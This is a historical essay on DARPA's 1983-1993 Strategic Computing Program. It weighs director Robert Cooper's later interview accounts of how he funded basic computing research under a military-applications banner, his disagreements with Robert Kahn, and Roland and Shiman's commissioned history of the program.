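# Robert S. Cooper's Later Account of DARPA's Strategic Computing Program

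## The program, the book and the interviews with Cooper

Strategic Computing was a research program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 1983 to 1993. It aimed for machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, understand speech, reason and plan well enough to help soldiers, pilots and naval commanders. DARPA is a small Pentagon agency that dates from 1958 and had 141 officials in 1981. It does almost none of its own research. Its program managers, most of whom leave after a few years, award contracts to universities and companies. Robert S. Cooper, an electrical engineer, directed the agency from July 1981 to July 1985 and secured the funding for Strategic Computing. The idea came from Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computer research office. When historians interviewed both men years later, Cooper and Kahn still disagreed about how to run such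 a program.

In *Strategic Computing*, a book-length history of the program, Roland and Shiman (2002) put its cost at $1 billion on top of DARPA's normal budget. In Washington, an "initiative" is a program with new money. DARPA therefore called it the Strategic Computing Initiative while selling the plan, and soon afterwards the Strategic Computing Program, since many administrators preferred not to keep reminding people that it was an add-on.

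The billion-dollar figure is a reconstruction. The historians never found a full accounting, so in May 1998 Roland filed a freedom-of-information request, and the Pentagon sent back two lists of payments that add up to $1,000,417,775.68. It is unclear from either list whether the sums were committed or spent. Secret funds also passed in and out of the budget, though Elias Kallis, a former head of program management in the computer office, estimated that the two flows roughly cancelled out. The total is probably about a billion dollars, but the exact figure is not reliable.

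### A plan in layers

DARPA issued its plan on 28 October 1983. Kahn had written a first version in September 1982, and the final one kept Kahn's picture of a pyramid in which each layer rests on the one below. From the bottom up:

- Infrastructure: the shared equipment and services that researchers needed. One example was MOSIS, an existing service that took chip designs from university researchers and sent them out for manufacture.
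- Microelectronics: faster and denser chips, some of them made of gallium arsenide instead of silicon.
- Architecture: new ways of organizing a computer, above all parallel machines, in which many processors work on a problem at once.
- Artificial intelligence: vision, speech recognition, the understanding of ordinary English, and expert systems, which are programs that apply a specialist's knowledge in the form of rules.
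- Applications: three military systems. The Army would get an autonomous land vehicle that found its own way across country, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to advise a fighter pilot in the cockpit, and the Navy a battle management system to help commanders plan.

Each layer of the program depended on the one below it. A vehicle that steers by camera needs vision software, the software needs a computer fast enough to process images as the vehicle moves, and the computer needs better chips. DARPA envisioned machines that would run ten billion instructions per second. In Roland and Shiman's view, Strategic Computing stood out because it tried to advance all of these technologies together under one master plan. Most research programs attack one problem after another, or fund a whole field and hope that all of it prospers.

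The "technology base" is the general-purpose part of this pyramid, consisting of the microelectronics, architecture and artificial intelligence that any particular use would depend on. An agency can get from such a base to something a pilot can use in two ways. With technology push, it funds the research and lets the uses follow. With technology pull, it picks a use first and bases the research on what that use needs.

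The idea of pull predates Cooper. Robert Fossum, his predecessor as director, told DARPA (2007) that colleges were especially good at "research push", whereas DARPA's own research, including in computer science, tended to follow the needs of its applications. But Fossum's idea of pull was much less specific than the 1983 plan's promise to deliver a robot vehicle. His examples were problems such as how sound travels under water, where the Navy needed an answer and research could reduce the uncertainty.

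Push and pull correspond loosely to the Pentagon's budget categories. Category 6.1 funds basic research. Category 6.2 funded what was then called exploratory development, which is work with some military purpose in view but well short of a weapon. The numbers have lasted, but Urban (2014), in a DARPA budget briefing, listed 6.2 as "applied research". Fossum remembered 6.1 as important but never a large share of the agency's budget.

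Kahn headed the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) from 1979 to 1985. The office had paid for much of American computer science since 1962. People inside DARPA used "transition" to mean a technology's move from the laboratory to industry or the armed services.

Accounts of Strategic Computing often mention two other programs of the period. Japan's Fifth Generation program, a ten-year effort to build intelligent computers, alarmed Congress after Japan announced it in October 1981. The other was President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the 1983 missile-defense program that the press called Star Wars. Critics suspected that Strategic Computing was part of SDI under another name.

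### Cooper before DARPA

Cooper first came to computers as a user. As he told Norberg (1993) in *An Interview with Robert S. Cooper*, he arrived at MIT in 1958, after military service and a master's degree at Ohio State, and wrote a doctoral thesis in plasma physics, using the campus IBM machines on equations that theory alone could not solve. He said the MIT way of solving problems was to "know what the answer is" and then find a clever route to it from first principles. He gradually moved from the MIT faculty to Lincoln Laboratory, the university's defense laboratory, where DARPA was funding research on how to tell a falling warhead from a decoy by radar. He then worked on laser weapons, and in the early 1970s he spent three years at the Pentagon coordinating the competing laser programs of the Army, Navy and Air Force. There he watched John Foster, the Pentagon's research chief, go through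 the whole research and procurement budget line by line with some twenty assistants. Cooper later ran NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and worked in industry before taking over DARPA, and in 1984 he added a second post as an assistant secretary of defense. This career had accustomed him to large engineering projects with a stated goal and a waiting customer. He knew few of the computer researchers DARPA had been supporting, and when asked about IPTO people he had met in those early years, he could name only J. C. R. Licklider, its founder.

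### A commissioned history

DARPA paid for most of the book in which Cooper's explanation appears, and the arrangement went badly. In March 1992 Keith Uncapher, who was working with a DARPA panel on the project, approached Alex Roland, a historian at Duke University. Roland proposed to write a 400-page history in three years, with Philip Shiman as research associate. That November, Roland and Shiman met Stephen Squires, then head of DARPA's computer office. Squires wanted them to work mainly from interviews with him and his colleagues and to tell the story as they saw it. The historians wanted to test that account against other evidence. Roland later thought that each side had left the meeting believing the other had given in.

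The contract took eight months to settle. Duke would promise only the historians' "best effort" to understand the program, while DARPA's agents wanted a manuscript that DARPA found acceptable. Duke got its way, but the dispute resumed when the contract came up for renewal, and the second contract, signed in February 1995, required the buyer's approval before publication. By then Squires had lost his post, and the new office director, Howard Frank, soon decided to cancel the project. Frank's reasoning made political sense. A favorable history would look like a whitewash, and DARPA's enemies would use an unfavorable one against it. Frank relented, then changed his mind again. Roland ended the project early when nobody would confirm the remaining funds in writing, and he and Duke covered the shortfall. Shiman, who had done most of the research and drafted four of the ten chapters, left at that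 point. Roland presumably wrote the chapters on how Cooper sold the program and how DARPA first managed it, since they were not among Shiman's four.

DARPA had promised the historians free access to its records but never fully provided it. Roland thought this was because officials could not see why anyone wanted the files, not because they were covering something up. Many of the best papers came from the garages, attics and basements of former employees. Lynn Conway, whom Cooper had brought in to help write the plan and run the program, brought several stacks of documents to her interview but would not let the historians look at any of them. The computer office had also abandoned or thrown out a roomful of its records during an office move.

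The interviews were as difficult as the documents. Veterans of the program disagreed about its goals, methods and achievements, but were reluctant to criticize one another on the record. Roland came to believe that they wanted an account they could all support, but he "never found such a view". He thought they had not lied to him but had not told him everything they knew.

DARPA commissioned this history and then tried to drop it, which makes it an odd source. Still, the quarrel is mildly reassuring, because DARPA never got the control it wanted and Roland published his own conclusions, several of them unflattering. The gaps in the records are a more serious worry, because they limit how far anyone can check what a former director says.

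### Which interviews exist

The book draws on only one interview with Cooper, which Roland and Shiman conducted together in Greenbelt, Maryland, on 12 May 1994. Every citation of a Cooper interview in the notes, including those to the two chapters that matter most here, refers to it, as does the only entry under Cooper's name in the list of sources. The interview was fairly long, since the notes cite pages as late as 68. On the same day the historians also met Robert Duncan, who succeeded Cooper as director, and Charles Buffalano, who had worked under Cooper at DARPA.

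The historians spent much more time with Kahn than with Cooper. They interviewed Kahn four times between August 1993 and July 1995 and drew on two older interviews. He also read a draft and sent comments, some of which Roland printed in the notes as corrections to the text. The notes include no such comments from Cooper. Where their accounts conflict, Kahn therefore had several chances to refine his version, while Cooper apparently had one.

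Arthur Norberg, a historian of computing, also interviewed Cooper on 3 September 1993, eight months before the other interview, in Cooper's office at Atlantic Aerospace Electronics, the company he then headed. The Charles Babbage Institute at the University of Minnesota holds the transcript as OH 255. Norberg was studying DARPA's influence on computer science in general, and much of the early conversation concerns missile defense, lasers and Pentagon management. Roland and Shiman used eighteen interviews from Norberg's project but not Cooper's, which appears in neither their notes nor their list of sources. The two transcripts are separate sources, and remarks from one should not be attributed to the other.

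DARPA interviewed its former directors in 2006 and 2007. Washington Headquarters Services, which handles public records for the Pentagon, has since released transcripts of the interviews with Robert Sproull, Stephen Lukasik, George Heilmeier, Fossum, Raymond Colladay, Craig Fields, Gary Denman, Larry Lynn and Tony Tether. No interview with Cooper has come to light, though one may have been recorded.

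Cooper's colleagues mention him in their interviews, but after two or three decades they had forgotten or misremembered some dates. Lynn told DARPA (2006) that he first took an interest in working there around "the end of the seventies", when Cooper asked him to be his deputy, but Cooper did not become director until July 1981. Tether, who ran an office under Cooper, told DARPA that he had forgotten exactly when Cooper left. Fossum began his interview by saying he took over in December 1976, but within minutes he correctly described a handover that Heilmeier only began to plan in August 1977. Written sources also contain errors. The abstract of the Norberg interview places Cooper's move to NASA in the early 1980s, when he was on his way to DARPA or already there. Roland and Shiman call him the longest-serving director in the agency's history, but DARPA's published list of directors shows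 Lukasik in the job from 1970 to 1975, which is at least as long.

### What Cooper's memory is good for

None of these slips changes the substance of what the speaker described. Lynn surely did get an offer from Cooper, whatever the year. It seems fair to make much the same allowance for Cooper, who spoke to Norberg eight years after leaving DARPA and to Roland and Shiman nearly nine years after. Documents should take precedence over his memory for dates, sums of money and the order of events. He is also only one of several witnesses to what Kahn or Congress thought.

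Cooper's own reasons are harder to establish. If he asked Congress for a robot vehicle partly to pay for general computer research, he had good reason not to write that down at the time, and a later interview may be the only place where he would admit it. But by May 1994 the program had ended without producing the intelligent machines it promised, and Cooper knew it. A reason he gave then could be the one he acted on in 1983 or one that made better sense of the outcome afterwards, and the interview alone isn't enough to tell which.

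The documents do not automatically settle the matter either. At one meeting of the project's advisory board, former participants dismissed a document that Roland and Shiman had cited because, they said, its writers had doctored it for Congress. The two historians asked whether any paper from the program could be taken at face value, and nobody could think of one. They noticed that this was convenient for the participants, whose memories count for more when the documents are trusted less, but they took the warning seriously. They gave high, though not absolute, weight to claims supported by both an interview and a document, and they circulated their draft among the people in it.

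Cooper also made public statements before the outcome was known. He testified to House committees in 1983 and 1984 and answered critics of the program in a computing journal in March 1985. He had a budget to defend each time, so these statements are not neutral either, but hindsight cannot have shaped them.

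## Cooper's case for promising applications to fund the technology base

Cooper gave his frankest account to Norberg in 1993, describing the whole scheme, including the part he had not advertised to Congress. That interview is the source for his plan to pay for basic research out of a development budget. Roland and Shiman's account is fairly consistent with it but concentrates on how he sold the program. They mostly paraphrase his reasoning, with short quotations from their 1994 interview with him.

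### Finding the money

Cooper told Norberg that the problem began with DARPA's basic research budget, which had stayed at about $100 million for many years and so bought less and less. His predecessors Heilmeier and Fossum had also favored larger projects, which supported fewer people and started fewer new lines of work. Cooper thought the balance had tipped too far toward big demonstrations, though he did not call this bad management.

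Cooper said that DARPA requested "hefty increases" for basic research in its 1981 and 1982 budgets, and that Congress cut the figure back to the old level both times. The 1981 budget predates his arrival, but he lobbied for the 1982 increase himself in the fall of 1981, without success.

Cooper told Norberg that people at IBM and at Cray Research, the supercomputer maker, did not want a government agency deciding the direction of computer design. He expected companies like these to resist any sharp rise in IPTO's budget. Their resistance also affected the choice of research. By Cooper's account, Kahn thought DARPA could avoid provoking IBM and Cray by concentrating on symbolic computing, in which a machine works with facts and rules instead of doing arithmetic. Artificial intelligence, the program's most famous ambition, needed this kind of computing, so pursuing it had a modest political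 advantage.

This left the 6.2 budget. Cooper proposed to keep basic research funding where it was and start a large, conspicuous 6.2 program with specific military objectives, built on technologies DARPA had already been supporting. Some of the new money would go to basic research. He told the universities that "no one will see it" because so much would be spent on everything else.

Cooper spoke to Norberg of raking off 30 or 40 million dollars from a program of 100 million. These were round, illustrative figures, and presumably annual. If so, the money would have increased a basic research budget stuck at about $100 million by 30 to 40 percent, when Congress had just refused any increase.

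Cooper and Kahn toured the main computer science departments, including MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. Cooper said the researchers disliked any specific objectives and wanted nothing to do with a program that had them. He promised that they would keep the previous year's basic research money and also get a share of the new money. "I sure knew what their price was," he told Norberg, laughing. By his account, they answered that they didn't like it but would do it if it meant more money.

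Cooper may have embellished this story in the ten years since. The bargain is still believable because it required little of the researchers. When Norberg remarked that they could go on doing what they had done before, Cooper agreed.

### Whose idea the technology base was

Roland and Shiman credit the idea of the technology base to Kahn rather than Cooper. They write that both men expected progress in the base to lead to important military uses, and that the two disagreed only about how to sell it. Cooper accepted in principle that researchers knew best where to turn next, but he could not sell that argument to Congress. He told Norberg that Kahn "knew exactly what he wanted to do," and that his own part was to work out which of Kahn's ideas mattered for defense and which were possible.

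Cooper had reason to think that Congress would not fund the technology base on its own. According to Roland and Shiman, he privately sounded out influential members of Congress and their aides about the program before the plan was finished. They were friendly, but advised him that getting $600 or $700 million on top of DARPA's existing computer budget would require a clear, hard-hitting proposal. Kahn's draft of September 1982 did not meet that standard. It asked for between $648 million and $730 million over six years, and Kahn expected only one or two specific military uses to reach critical mass in that time.

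One passage in Roland and Shiman's book presents Cooper's objection as a series of questions about what a technology base would allow anyone to do, what new weapons it would give a commander in the field, and by what date. The Good Science Project, a science-policy group, reprints the passage in its history of the program's military projects as a description of Cooper's thought process. But the wording is Roland and Shiman's, and they cite no interview for it. The passage is probably a fair rendering of what Cooper told them in 1994, but it should not be quoted as his own words.

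Cooper was therefore defending a way to pay for Kahn's technology base. He also believed that military uses, once chosen, would drive the research. He held this belief about the whole Pentagon, so it was more than a sales pitch.

### Why good technology stays in the laboratory

Cooper told Norberg that when he arrived in 1981, the pipeline was "absolutely choked" with usable technology that nobody was putting into weapons. He said this was because the manager of a new tank or spacecraft has complete authority over it and takes the blame if it fails, so he chooses parts that have worked for decades. Cooper joked that a spacecraft manager would refuse anything less than 20 years old, and would want somebody else to have used it for 10 or 15 of those years. He thought the Japanese did better because they planned and invested over longer periods and gave more people a say in what a project should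 be.

From this he drew his view of DARPA's purpose. Laboratory work is cheap, since it needs only a few people, existing equipment and a little money each year. It yields new materials, devices and techniques, but eventually someone has to work out what they are good for and get somebody to use them. For Cooper, that meant combining several technologies into a system that did something the armed services cared about and then showing it to them, which he said would cost tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. The demonstration shifts the risk to DARPA. A cautious manager will not risk a career on a laboratory result, but may well adopt something that DARPA has already built and run.

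Cooper's example was gallium arsenide. Researchers had studied it for 10 or 15 years, and Cooper told Norberg that DARPA then spent heavily on pilot factories at Rockwell and elsewhere, and on radar modules at Raytheon. He deliberately chose defense contractors because he expected that once a company had mastered the material, it would propose it for every suitable weapon.

This theory is in some tension with his complaint about the budget. Cooper thought DARPA had neglected basic research in favor of big demonstrations, but also that big demonstrations were what got technology adopted. DARPA could act on both views only if it had enough money for both research and demonstrations, which is presumably why a large new program appealed to him much more than reshuffling the old one.

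Inside DARPA, Cooper required every project, including basic research, to have what he called a "pin thread of logic", a line of reasoning, however thin, connecting the work to a military capability that would make a real difference. He acknowledged a debt to Heilmeier, who had asked program managers similar questions in the 1970s. Buffalano enforced the rule in the basic research offices and Lynn in the more applied ones, despite much resistance. When Norberg suggested that it might be self-serving to call this a good process, Cooper pointed to how much DARPA had produced in those years. That is weak evidence, because defense spending was also rising fast. The rule seems to have been easy to satisfy, since a machine vision researcher could surely have supplied a pin thread in a paragraph. That may be how Cooper managed to impose it on the same people to whom he was quietly offering basic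 research money.

Cooper was stricter about new computers. He required a university and a company to propose each one jointly, so that the company could turn a successful design into a product the Pentagon could buy. He told Norberg that the university researchers disliked the rule. He suspected the companies did too, but put up with the academics to get the money. Norberg asked whether this explained why the firms that joined, such as Bolt, Beranek and Newman, had mostly done defense research before. Cooper thought it probably did, and added that some computer makers were protecting their proprietary rights. If he was right, the rule worked best with companies that already dealt with the Pentagon and did less to bring in new ones.

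### The pilot's associate and the F-22

Cooper's clearest case of technology pull was the pilot's associate. He told Norberg that he had demanded several projects from Kahn applying artificial intelligence to identifiable military systems, but "never did get it from him." Buffalano and Conway defined the projects instead, with help from the contractor BDM. The Good Science Project gives much of the credit to Clinton Kelly, a DARPA program manager.

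The intended customer was the F-22 fighter program, then in the planning stage. Cooper had agreed with Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon research chief who had hired him, to try to get some artificial intelligence into the plane. The F-22 would be fast and stealthy, with many sensors and only one person aboard, and there was concern that the pilot would have too much to do. Cooper used the phrase "windows of opportunity" for cases like this, where a design was still open and had a problem that the new technology might solve.

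In the October 1983 plan, as Roland and Shiman describe it, DARPA worked down the pyramid from uses like this one and set figures for the technology that each would need. For example, DARPA wanted the robot vehicle to cover 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers per hour. The planners estimated that this would take an expert system of about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rules per second. Expert systems of the day had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 per second. The vehicle's vision system would need at least 10 billion instructions per second, while existing machines could execute 30 or 40 million. Even if these estimates were imprecise, they were more useful to a computer designer than a request for something faster.

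Cooper told Norberg that he demanded timetables as well as quantities so that researchers would have specific goals to reach, and that he wanted enough spending in each area to make success possible. According to Roland and Shiman, Kahn, under pressure from Cooper, asked computer scientists around the country to predict where their fields could be in five or ten years with suitable funding, and DARPA turned the answers into the time lines at the back of the plan. DARPA was therefore holding researchers to their own community's forecasts, although it had asked the forecasters to be ambitious.

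The prospect of the fighter attracted industry, as Cooper's theory predicts. According to the Good Science Project, work on the pilot's associate began in 1986, with DARPA giving Lockheed $13.2 million and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million. Both companies agreed to cover half the development costs because they expected an advantage in bidding for the Advanced Tactical Fighter, the program that led to the F-22. In March 1988 Lockheed showed its version in a cockpit simulation, where it dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on evasive action. It took 180 minutes to get through 30 minutes of flight. A second demonstration in November 1989 also went well, and the Air Force kept working toward a version that could fly, but by about 1991 it was fairly clear that the project would never be finished.

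There is less evidence that the pilot's associate drove the underlying research. The Good Science Project gives one example. In 1983 DARPA, with uses like the cockpit in mind, approved $6 million for Texas Instruments to build a compact computer for artificial intelligence programs, on condition that the company put $6 million into software. But the managers of the pilot's associate had no authority over the managers funding the speech recognition and computers their project needed, so they couldn't insist that the research suit it. Because Cooper had sold the program on its military systems, work on those systems had to begin at about the same time as the research they depended on, before anyone knew what that research would produce.

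### Cooper's two tests of success

At the end of their conversation Norberg asked what counted as success in Cooper's DARPA, and Cooper gave him two criteria.

Cooper judged the program's basic research by the people it trained. He had wanted to support more graduate students in computer science, mainly at the five universities that dominated the field but also at one or two new centers. The students would become experts in chip design, expert systems, machine vision or speech recognition, and then take those skills into industry, particularly the defense industry. Cooper believed the program had done this, and said he met such people every day. He described a Stanford graduate who went to Lockheed, built an expert system to control spacecraft, and then left to found a company that sold the software for $60,000 a copy to run power stations and chemical plants, among other things. Cooper called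 both the man and the company products of DARPA.

He also sat on that company's board, and on the board of another of his examples, the supercomputer maker Kendall Square Research. These were successes he happened to know about. He did not give Norberg a count of graduates or an estimate of how many of them DARPA would have supported anyway.

The test for the rest of the program was whether its ideas had reached military systems, and Cooper was much less sure that they had. He said that some had and that some would turn out to be very important, but that the outcome was still undecided. Norberg suggested to him that the successes had all come in expert systems and networking. Cooper thought that language processing had reached some cockpits and that new chips were being used for signal processing, but he admitted that he had never gone back to check. He called the result "a mixed bag" and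 did not think the money had been wasted.

This is a lenient standard for a billion-dollar program, especially from someone who had demanded goals and dates from everybody else. The first test is very easy to pass. A student who spends several years on machine vision will graduate whether or not the robot vehicle works, so the program could have passed even if all three military systems had failed. That is fine if the purpose was to train people, but Cooper had led with a different purpose when he made his case to Congress.

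### Was it honest?

By Cooper's own account, the scheme relied on Congress not noticing part of it. Congress had twice refused to increase funding for basic research, so finding the money under another heading bypassed legislators without changing their minds.

In Cooper's defense, the military projects were real. They had managers, contractors and partners in the armed services, and he badly wanted them to work. By his own figures, $60 million or $70 million of every $100 million would have gone to the program as advertised. DARPA also openly named the technology base, which included general-purpose research, in the plan it published in October 1983. Roland and Shiman report that Kahn's draft from that May had allotted only $130.5 million of the first $689 million to applications. But Congress could not see how much of the technology base money would support research with no particular objective.

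The budget categories were also less strict than they sound. DARPA had been paying for some of IPTO's work out of 6.2 since the early 1970s, according to Roland and Shiman, and the office sometimes rewrote universities' budget requests in language that Congress would like. Cooper was extending an old practice, which doesn't excuse him but does make it less likely that experienced congressional staff were completely fooled.

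When Cooper said that no one would see it, he was also selling the program to the researchers who were listening, so he had good reason to exaggerate how freely they could use their share of the money. It was hardly a secret, since he had told every major computer science department in the country.

These points weaken the charge but don't refute it. If Cooper thought a third of the program should go to open-ended research, he could have told the committees so and defended it. Presumably he didn't because they would have cut it, but that decision was Congress's to make. He may well have been right about the value of the research, but any official who wants to get around a legislature believes he is right, so that belief can't justify doing it.

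This approach also had a practical drawback. Legislators who think they are funding a robot vehicle will ask about the vehicle, and an agency that privately counts graduate students as the return has no good answer when the vehicle is late. Roland and Shiman argue more broadly that agencies promise what they must to win money and obscure the results when they fail, and that Strategic Computing escaped the critical review that a billion dollars of public money warranted. They wanted Congress to require such reviews for any project on that scale. Kahn, whose field stood to gain most from the arrangement, would in their words have "preferred more truth in advertising."

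## Kahn's objection and the historians' judgement of Cooper's leadership

Kahn objected to the advertising, but he also thought Cooper was asking researchers for a list of results with dates, which they could not honestly provide.

### Why Kahn would not name the results

Kahn liked to compare research to the Lewis and Clark expedition. Asking the explorers beforehand what they would find made no sense, because if they had known, they would not have needed to go. Roland and Shiman explain that, in Kahn's view, early findings in research at the frontier open up some possibilities and close off others, so the plan has to change as results come in.

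Cooper had run a NASA center, and Kahn and his colleagues suspected him of bringing NASA's methods to DARPA. In the Apollo program, engineers picked a goal that was within reach of known technology and worked backward from it to a series of steps with deadlines. Kahn accepted this as a way to run an engineering project. But nobody knew which line of research would lead to a machine that could see or plan, so he wanted to start several at once and continue whichever ones did well.

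Kahn expected the technology base to lead to military uses because its parts were general. Once researchers had a good program for interpreting images, for example, both a photo analyst and a robot vehicle could use it. Kahn's career offered some support for this. He had helped design the ARPANET, a pioneering computer network that DARPA built so that researchers could share expensive machines. People turned out to want it for electronic mail, which Roland and Shiman say nobody had foreseen. Kahn also believed that the budget cuts of the 1970s had left computer science with more good people and ideas than it had money for, so the field would quickly put new funds to use.

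Kahn's position makes it hard to know when to stop funding a line of research, because a sponsor can't easily tell slow progress from a dead end if the work never has to pass a test by a certain date. Kahn relied on his own judgement and his close knowledge of the field. That may have worked well for him, but it required Congress to trust one official's hunches, and Heilmeier had rejected much the same argument from Licklider in the 1970s. When Roland and Shiman described Kahn's case in a draft as an act of faith, Kahn replied, "not quite—it was a carrot."

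The comparison with Lewis and Clark also slightly supports Cooper's position. President Jefferson had told them to find a route to the Pacific, so they had a destination and could tell whether they were getting closer. Cooper wanted a destination too, though he also wanted an arrival date. Kahn didn't think he and Cooper had been very far apart. He told the historians that it was less a dispute than "a failure to come to a meeting of the minds."

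### Three drafts

In his draft of September 1982, Kahn proposed work on microelectronics, supercomputers and artificial intelligence, and justified the cost by pointing to Japan. He thought each field deserved money on its own merits, so he did not present them as depending on one another. He listed sixteen kinds of AI software, sorted by how soon work on them could start, and called them "generic applications." Military uses such as a pilot's assistant were "specific applications," most of which would come in a later program. Roland and Shiman suspect that Kahn chose this odd terminology because Cooper wanted applications, and that he gave the name to research he already wanted to do.

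Kahn conceded much more in May 1983. The program would now last ten years, and its second phase would produce a pilot's assistant, a battle management system and a robot submarine. Cooper's later remark to Norberg that he never got military projects out of Kahn is therefore too strong. The Soviet Union also replaced Japan as the main threat. Kahn now called the work "an engineering development program" and set aside only 25 to 30 percent of the money for universities and most of the rest for industry.

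Kahn also set numerical targets. Signal processors, which could then perform 10 to 50 million operations per second, would reach a billion in 1986 and a trillion in 1990. Speech systems would understand 10,000 words in an office and 500 in a noisy place such as a cockpit. He gave dates only for the hardware, presumably because he felt much less sure of the AI targets.

The May draft contained the first version of the pyramid. Kahn's stated goals were a new class of intelligent computers and a strong technology base; military uses were not the main goal. The next page had a NASA-style time line, which Buffalano had worked out with Kahn and Craig Fields, who later became director of DARPA. The draft gave researchers the pyramid to look at and Congress the time line.

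Cooper still didn't think he could sell the draft. In the late summer of 1983 Kahn went into the hospital for elective surgery, and Cooper gave the job of rewriting it to Lynn Conway. She had arrived that August from Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, where she had made her name by turning Carver Mead's ideas about chip design into a textbook and a course that universities could teach. DARPA had hired her to run Strategic Computing under Kahn. She took a team, mostly from Kahn's own office, to the premises of BDM, which was preparing a bid to provide support services for the program. There she started over, which she called a "clear and reset." Kahn's deputy, Duane Adams, visited him in the hospital and said that Cooper wanted the draft made crisper. On the next visit Adams reported that Cooper thought it was terrible and that Conway was redoing it from scratch.

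Conway kept most of Kahn's content but reversed his argument, which had run from the bottom of the pyramid up. In the October plan, "applications drive requirements of intelligent functions," and those functions determine what computers and chips the program needs. The plan replaced the submarine with a land vehicle. Kahn had already cut his AI topics to twelve, and the plan cut them to four and tied each to at least one application. The land vehicle would drive the work on vision, the pilot's associate would drive speech, and battle management would drive the understanding of ordinary English. All three would drive expert systems.

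When Kahn returned, he found the document "punchy" and "inflammatory." He agreed to add the missing time lines if neither his name nor Conway's appeared on the document. Roland and Shiman attribute this to embarrassment and jealousy, though they are guessing at his motives. The new time lines covered AI as well as hardware. For example, expert systems were to run at five times real time by 1993, processing 100 seconds of events in 20 seconds.

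Kahn still got part of what he wanted. The planners warned readers not to treat the charts as a fixed schedule, and at the top of the pyramid, above the three military systems, they put a broad base of machine intelligence technology, which had been Kahn's goal all along.

### Two models in one plan

Roland and Shiman call their chapter on Cooper "Salesman," partly as praise. They think Kahn would have struggled to sell such an ambitious program without him. Cooper knew how to connect Kahn's ideas to the Reagan defense buildup and to congressional worries about Japan. They also say he changed the program while selling it. Paul Losleben, one of the program managers, remembered a growing "competition between the two Bobs as to whose program it was."

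The historians' main criticism is that the October plan combined two models of research, push and pull, that did not fit together. They accept that either can work alone. Someone managing the robot vehicle in 1984, for example, depends on vision software that nobody has written yet. He can wait for it and miss his deadlines. He can buy existing equipment, but then his project is ordinary engineering and no longer pulls the research along. Or he can count on the research to arrive on schedule, in which case it probably isn't very ambitious. The plan did not specify which he should do. A July 1983 revision of Kahn's draft even included an admission that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs," which nobody can schedule. The plan also had no mechanism for getting the vehicle's needs to the chip designers, or for getting new chips into the vehicle.

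Roland and Shiman also complain that the plan left it unclear whether the applications were supposed to pull the research or were "window dressing" for the technology base. Given what Cooper had promised the universities, the vagueness was probably deliberate, since a clearer plan would have upset either them or Congress. It made sense as a way to sell the program, but the program managers needed to know what the program was for in order to run it.

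Two outsiders had doubts about both Kahn's and Cooper's positions. They sat on a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. In December 1984 the panel reported favorably on military uses of the new computing, but the two dissented in part. Robert Everett, the president of Mitre, thought the armed services needed a better understanding of their own problems more than they needed faster computers. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360, feared that the program would waste a generation of young scientists on problems that were not yet ripe. Roland and Shiman conclude that neither Kahn nor Cooper had listened very carefully to what the services wanted. This criticism is more serious for Cooper because his whole case depended on having a customer.

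### Creative tension

Once Congress had approved the money, both Kahn and Conway thought it was their job to run the program. Conway's title was Assistant Director for Strategic Computing. Kahn thought this made her his assistant, while Conway apparently thought it made her Cooper's. Cooper could easily have settled the matter, but he didn't. Kahn remembered him calling the arrangement "creative tension." Roland and Shiman think he was using Conway to stop Kahn from taking the program back to his original idea. For the first half of 1984 the two struggled for control, and the program had no unified leadership.

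In July 1984 Cooper moved Strategic Computing out of IPTO and into his own office. Kahn remained head of IPTO but was responsible only for technical development within the program. Conway became chief scientist of DARPA and now clearly reported to Cooper. Buffalano, who had worked for Cooper at NASA, became director of applications and appeared between Cooper and Conway on the organization chart. He believed DARPA had a lot to learn from NASA about managing big science, and he once took Kahn to the Goddard center to hear it firsthand. According to a story Kahn's supporters enjoyed telling, Goddard's chief scientist listened to a description of DARPA's methods and said DARPA already had the better system.

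This reorganization lasted about four months. In November 1984 Cooper created a separate Engineering Applications Office under Clinton Kelly and moved Conway into it. Roland and Shiman offer several possible reasons, which could all be true. Kelly's projects may have needed an office that could work closely with the armed services, Cooper may not have trusted Kahn to give applications enough attention, or he may have wanted to keep Kahn and Conway apart. The people building the military systems now worked in a different office from most of those developing the technology the systems needed. This was a strange way to organize a program that depended on connecting the two. When the historians wrote in a draft that Buffalano's job had been to keep the tension from turning into a feud, Kahn commented, "You mean did turn into."

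Work continued despite the quarrel. DARPA divided the program into twelve parts, each with its own manager, and Cooper reviewed their plans at monthly meetings. In its first year the program produced 39 research contracts, 16 of them with industry and 15 with universities. In January 1984, with Congress pressing for more competition in defense contracts, Cooper told the managers to open research contracts to competing bids whenever possible. This may have bothered them more than the quarrel did, because they were used to telephoning a researcher they trusted and more or less agreeing on a project. Losleben said that he had twice his old budget and was accomplishing less, because he had lost the freedom to work directly with researchers.

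All three leaders left in 1985. Conway went to the University of Michigan in March, Cooper left in July at the end of the four years he had promised to serve, and Kahn left that fall to start a nonprofit research organization. Strategic Computing had already disappeared from DARPA's organization chart by February and did not reappear until June 1986. The individual projects had managers and schedules, but nobody was responsible for making sure the projects fitted together.

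### Cooper's diagnosis

Cooper gave his own explanation to Roland and Shiman in 1994. "Bob was a content person entirely," he said of Kahn. In Cooper's account, Kahn had the goals and tasks worked out in his head down to the smallest detail, but "he didn't ever write things down." Cooper considered Conway a process person and just what the program needed, and he had thought the two could be a "dynamic duo." In his view, the program had more process while DARPA was writing the plan than while it was carrying the plan out. He said they had tried to turn the plan into a working management document, but Kahn's style made this impossible.

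Other witnesses, including Kahn, support much of this. Kahn told an earlier interviewer that he preferred to set up a project and run it himself, because he and his colleagues couldn't explain what they wanted well enough to write it down. One colleague said that Kahn would hand you a brush, show you the fence and paint one board. The nearest thing he had to a written system was a grid of computer types and grant sizes, which ranged from $50,000 for an exploratory study to more than $1 million for a working machine. The grid helped his staff see what sort of projects he wanted, but it did not show how the results would be combined in a robot vehicle.

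Even so, Cooper's diagnosis omits his own role. He had chosen to leave the relationship between Kahn and Conway undefined, and from July 1984 the program was in his own office. If it lacked process during his last year, he was the person best placed to supply it. He also told the historians that the plan "was for public consumption, not for private management," but he had ordered it rewritten to suit himself. If he wanted a plan that people could manage from, he should have asked Conway for a different kind of document.

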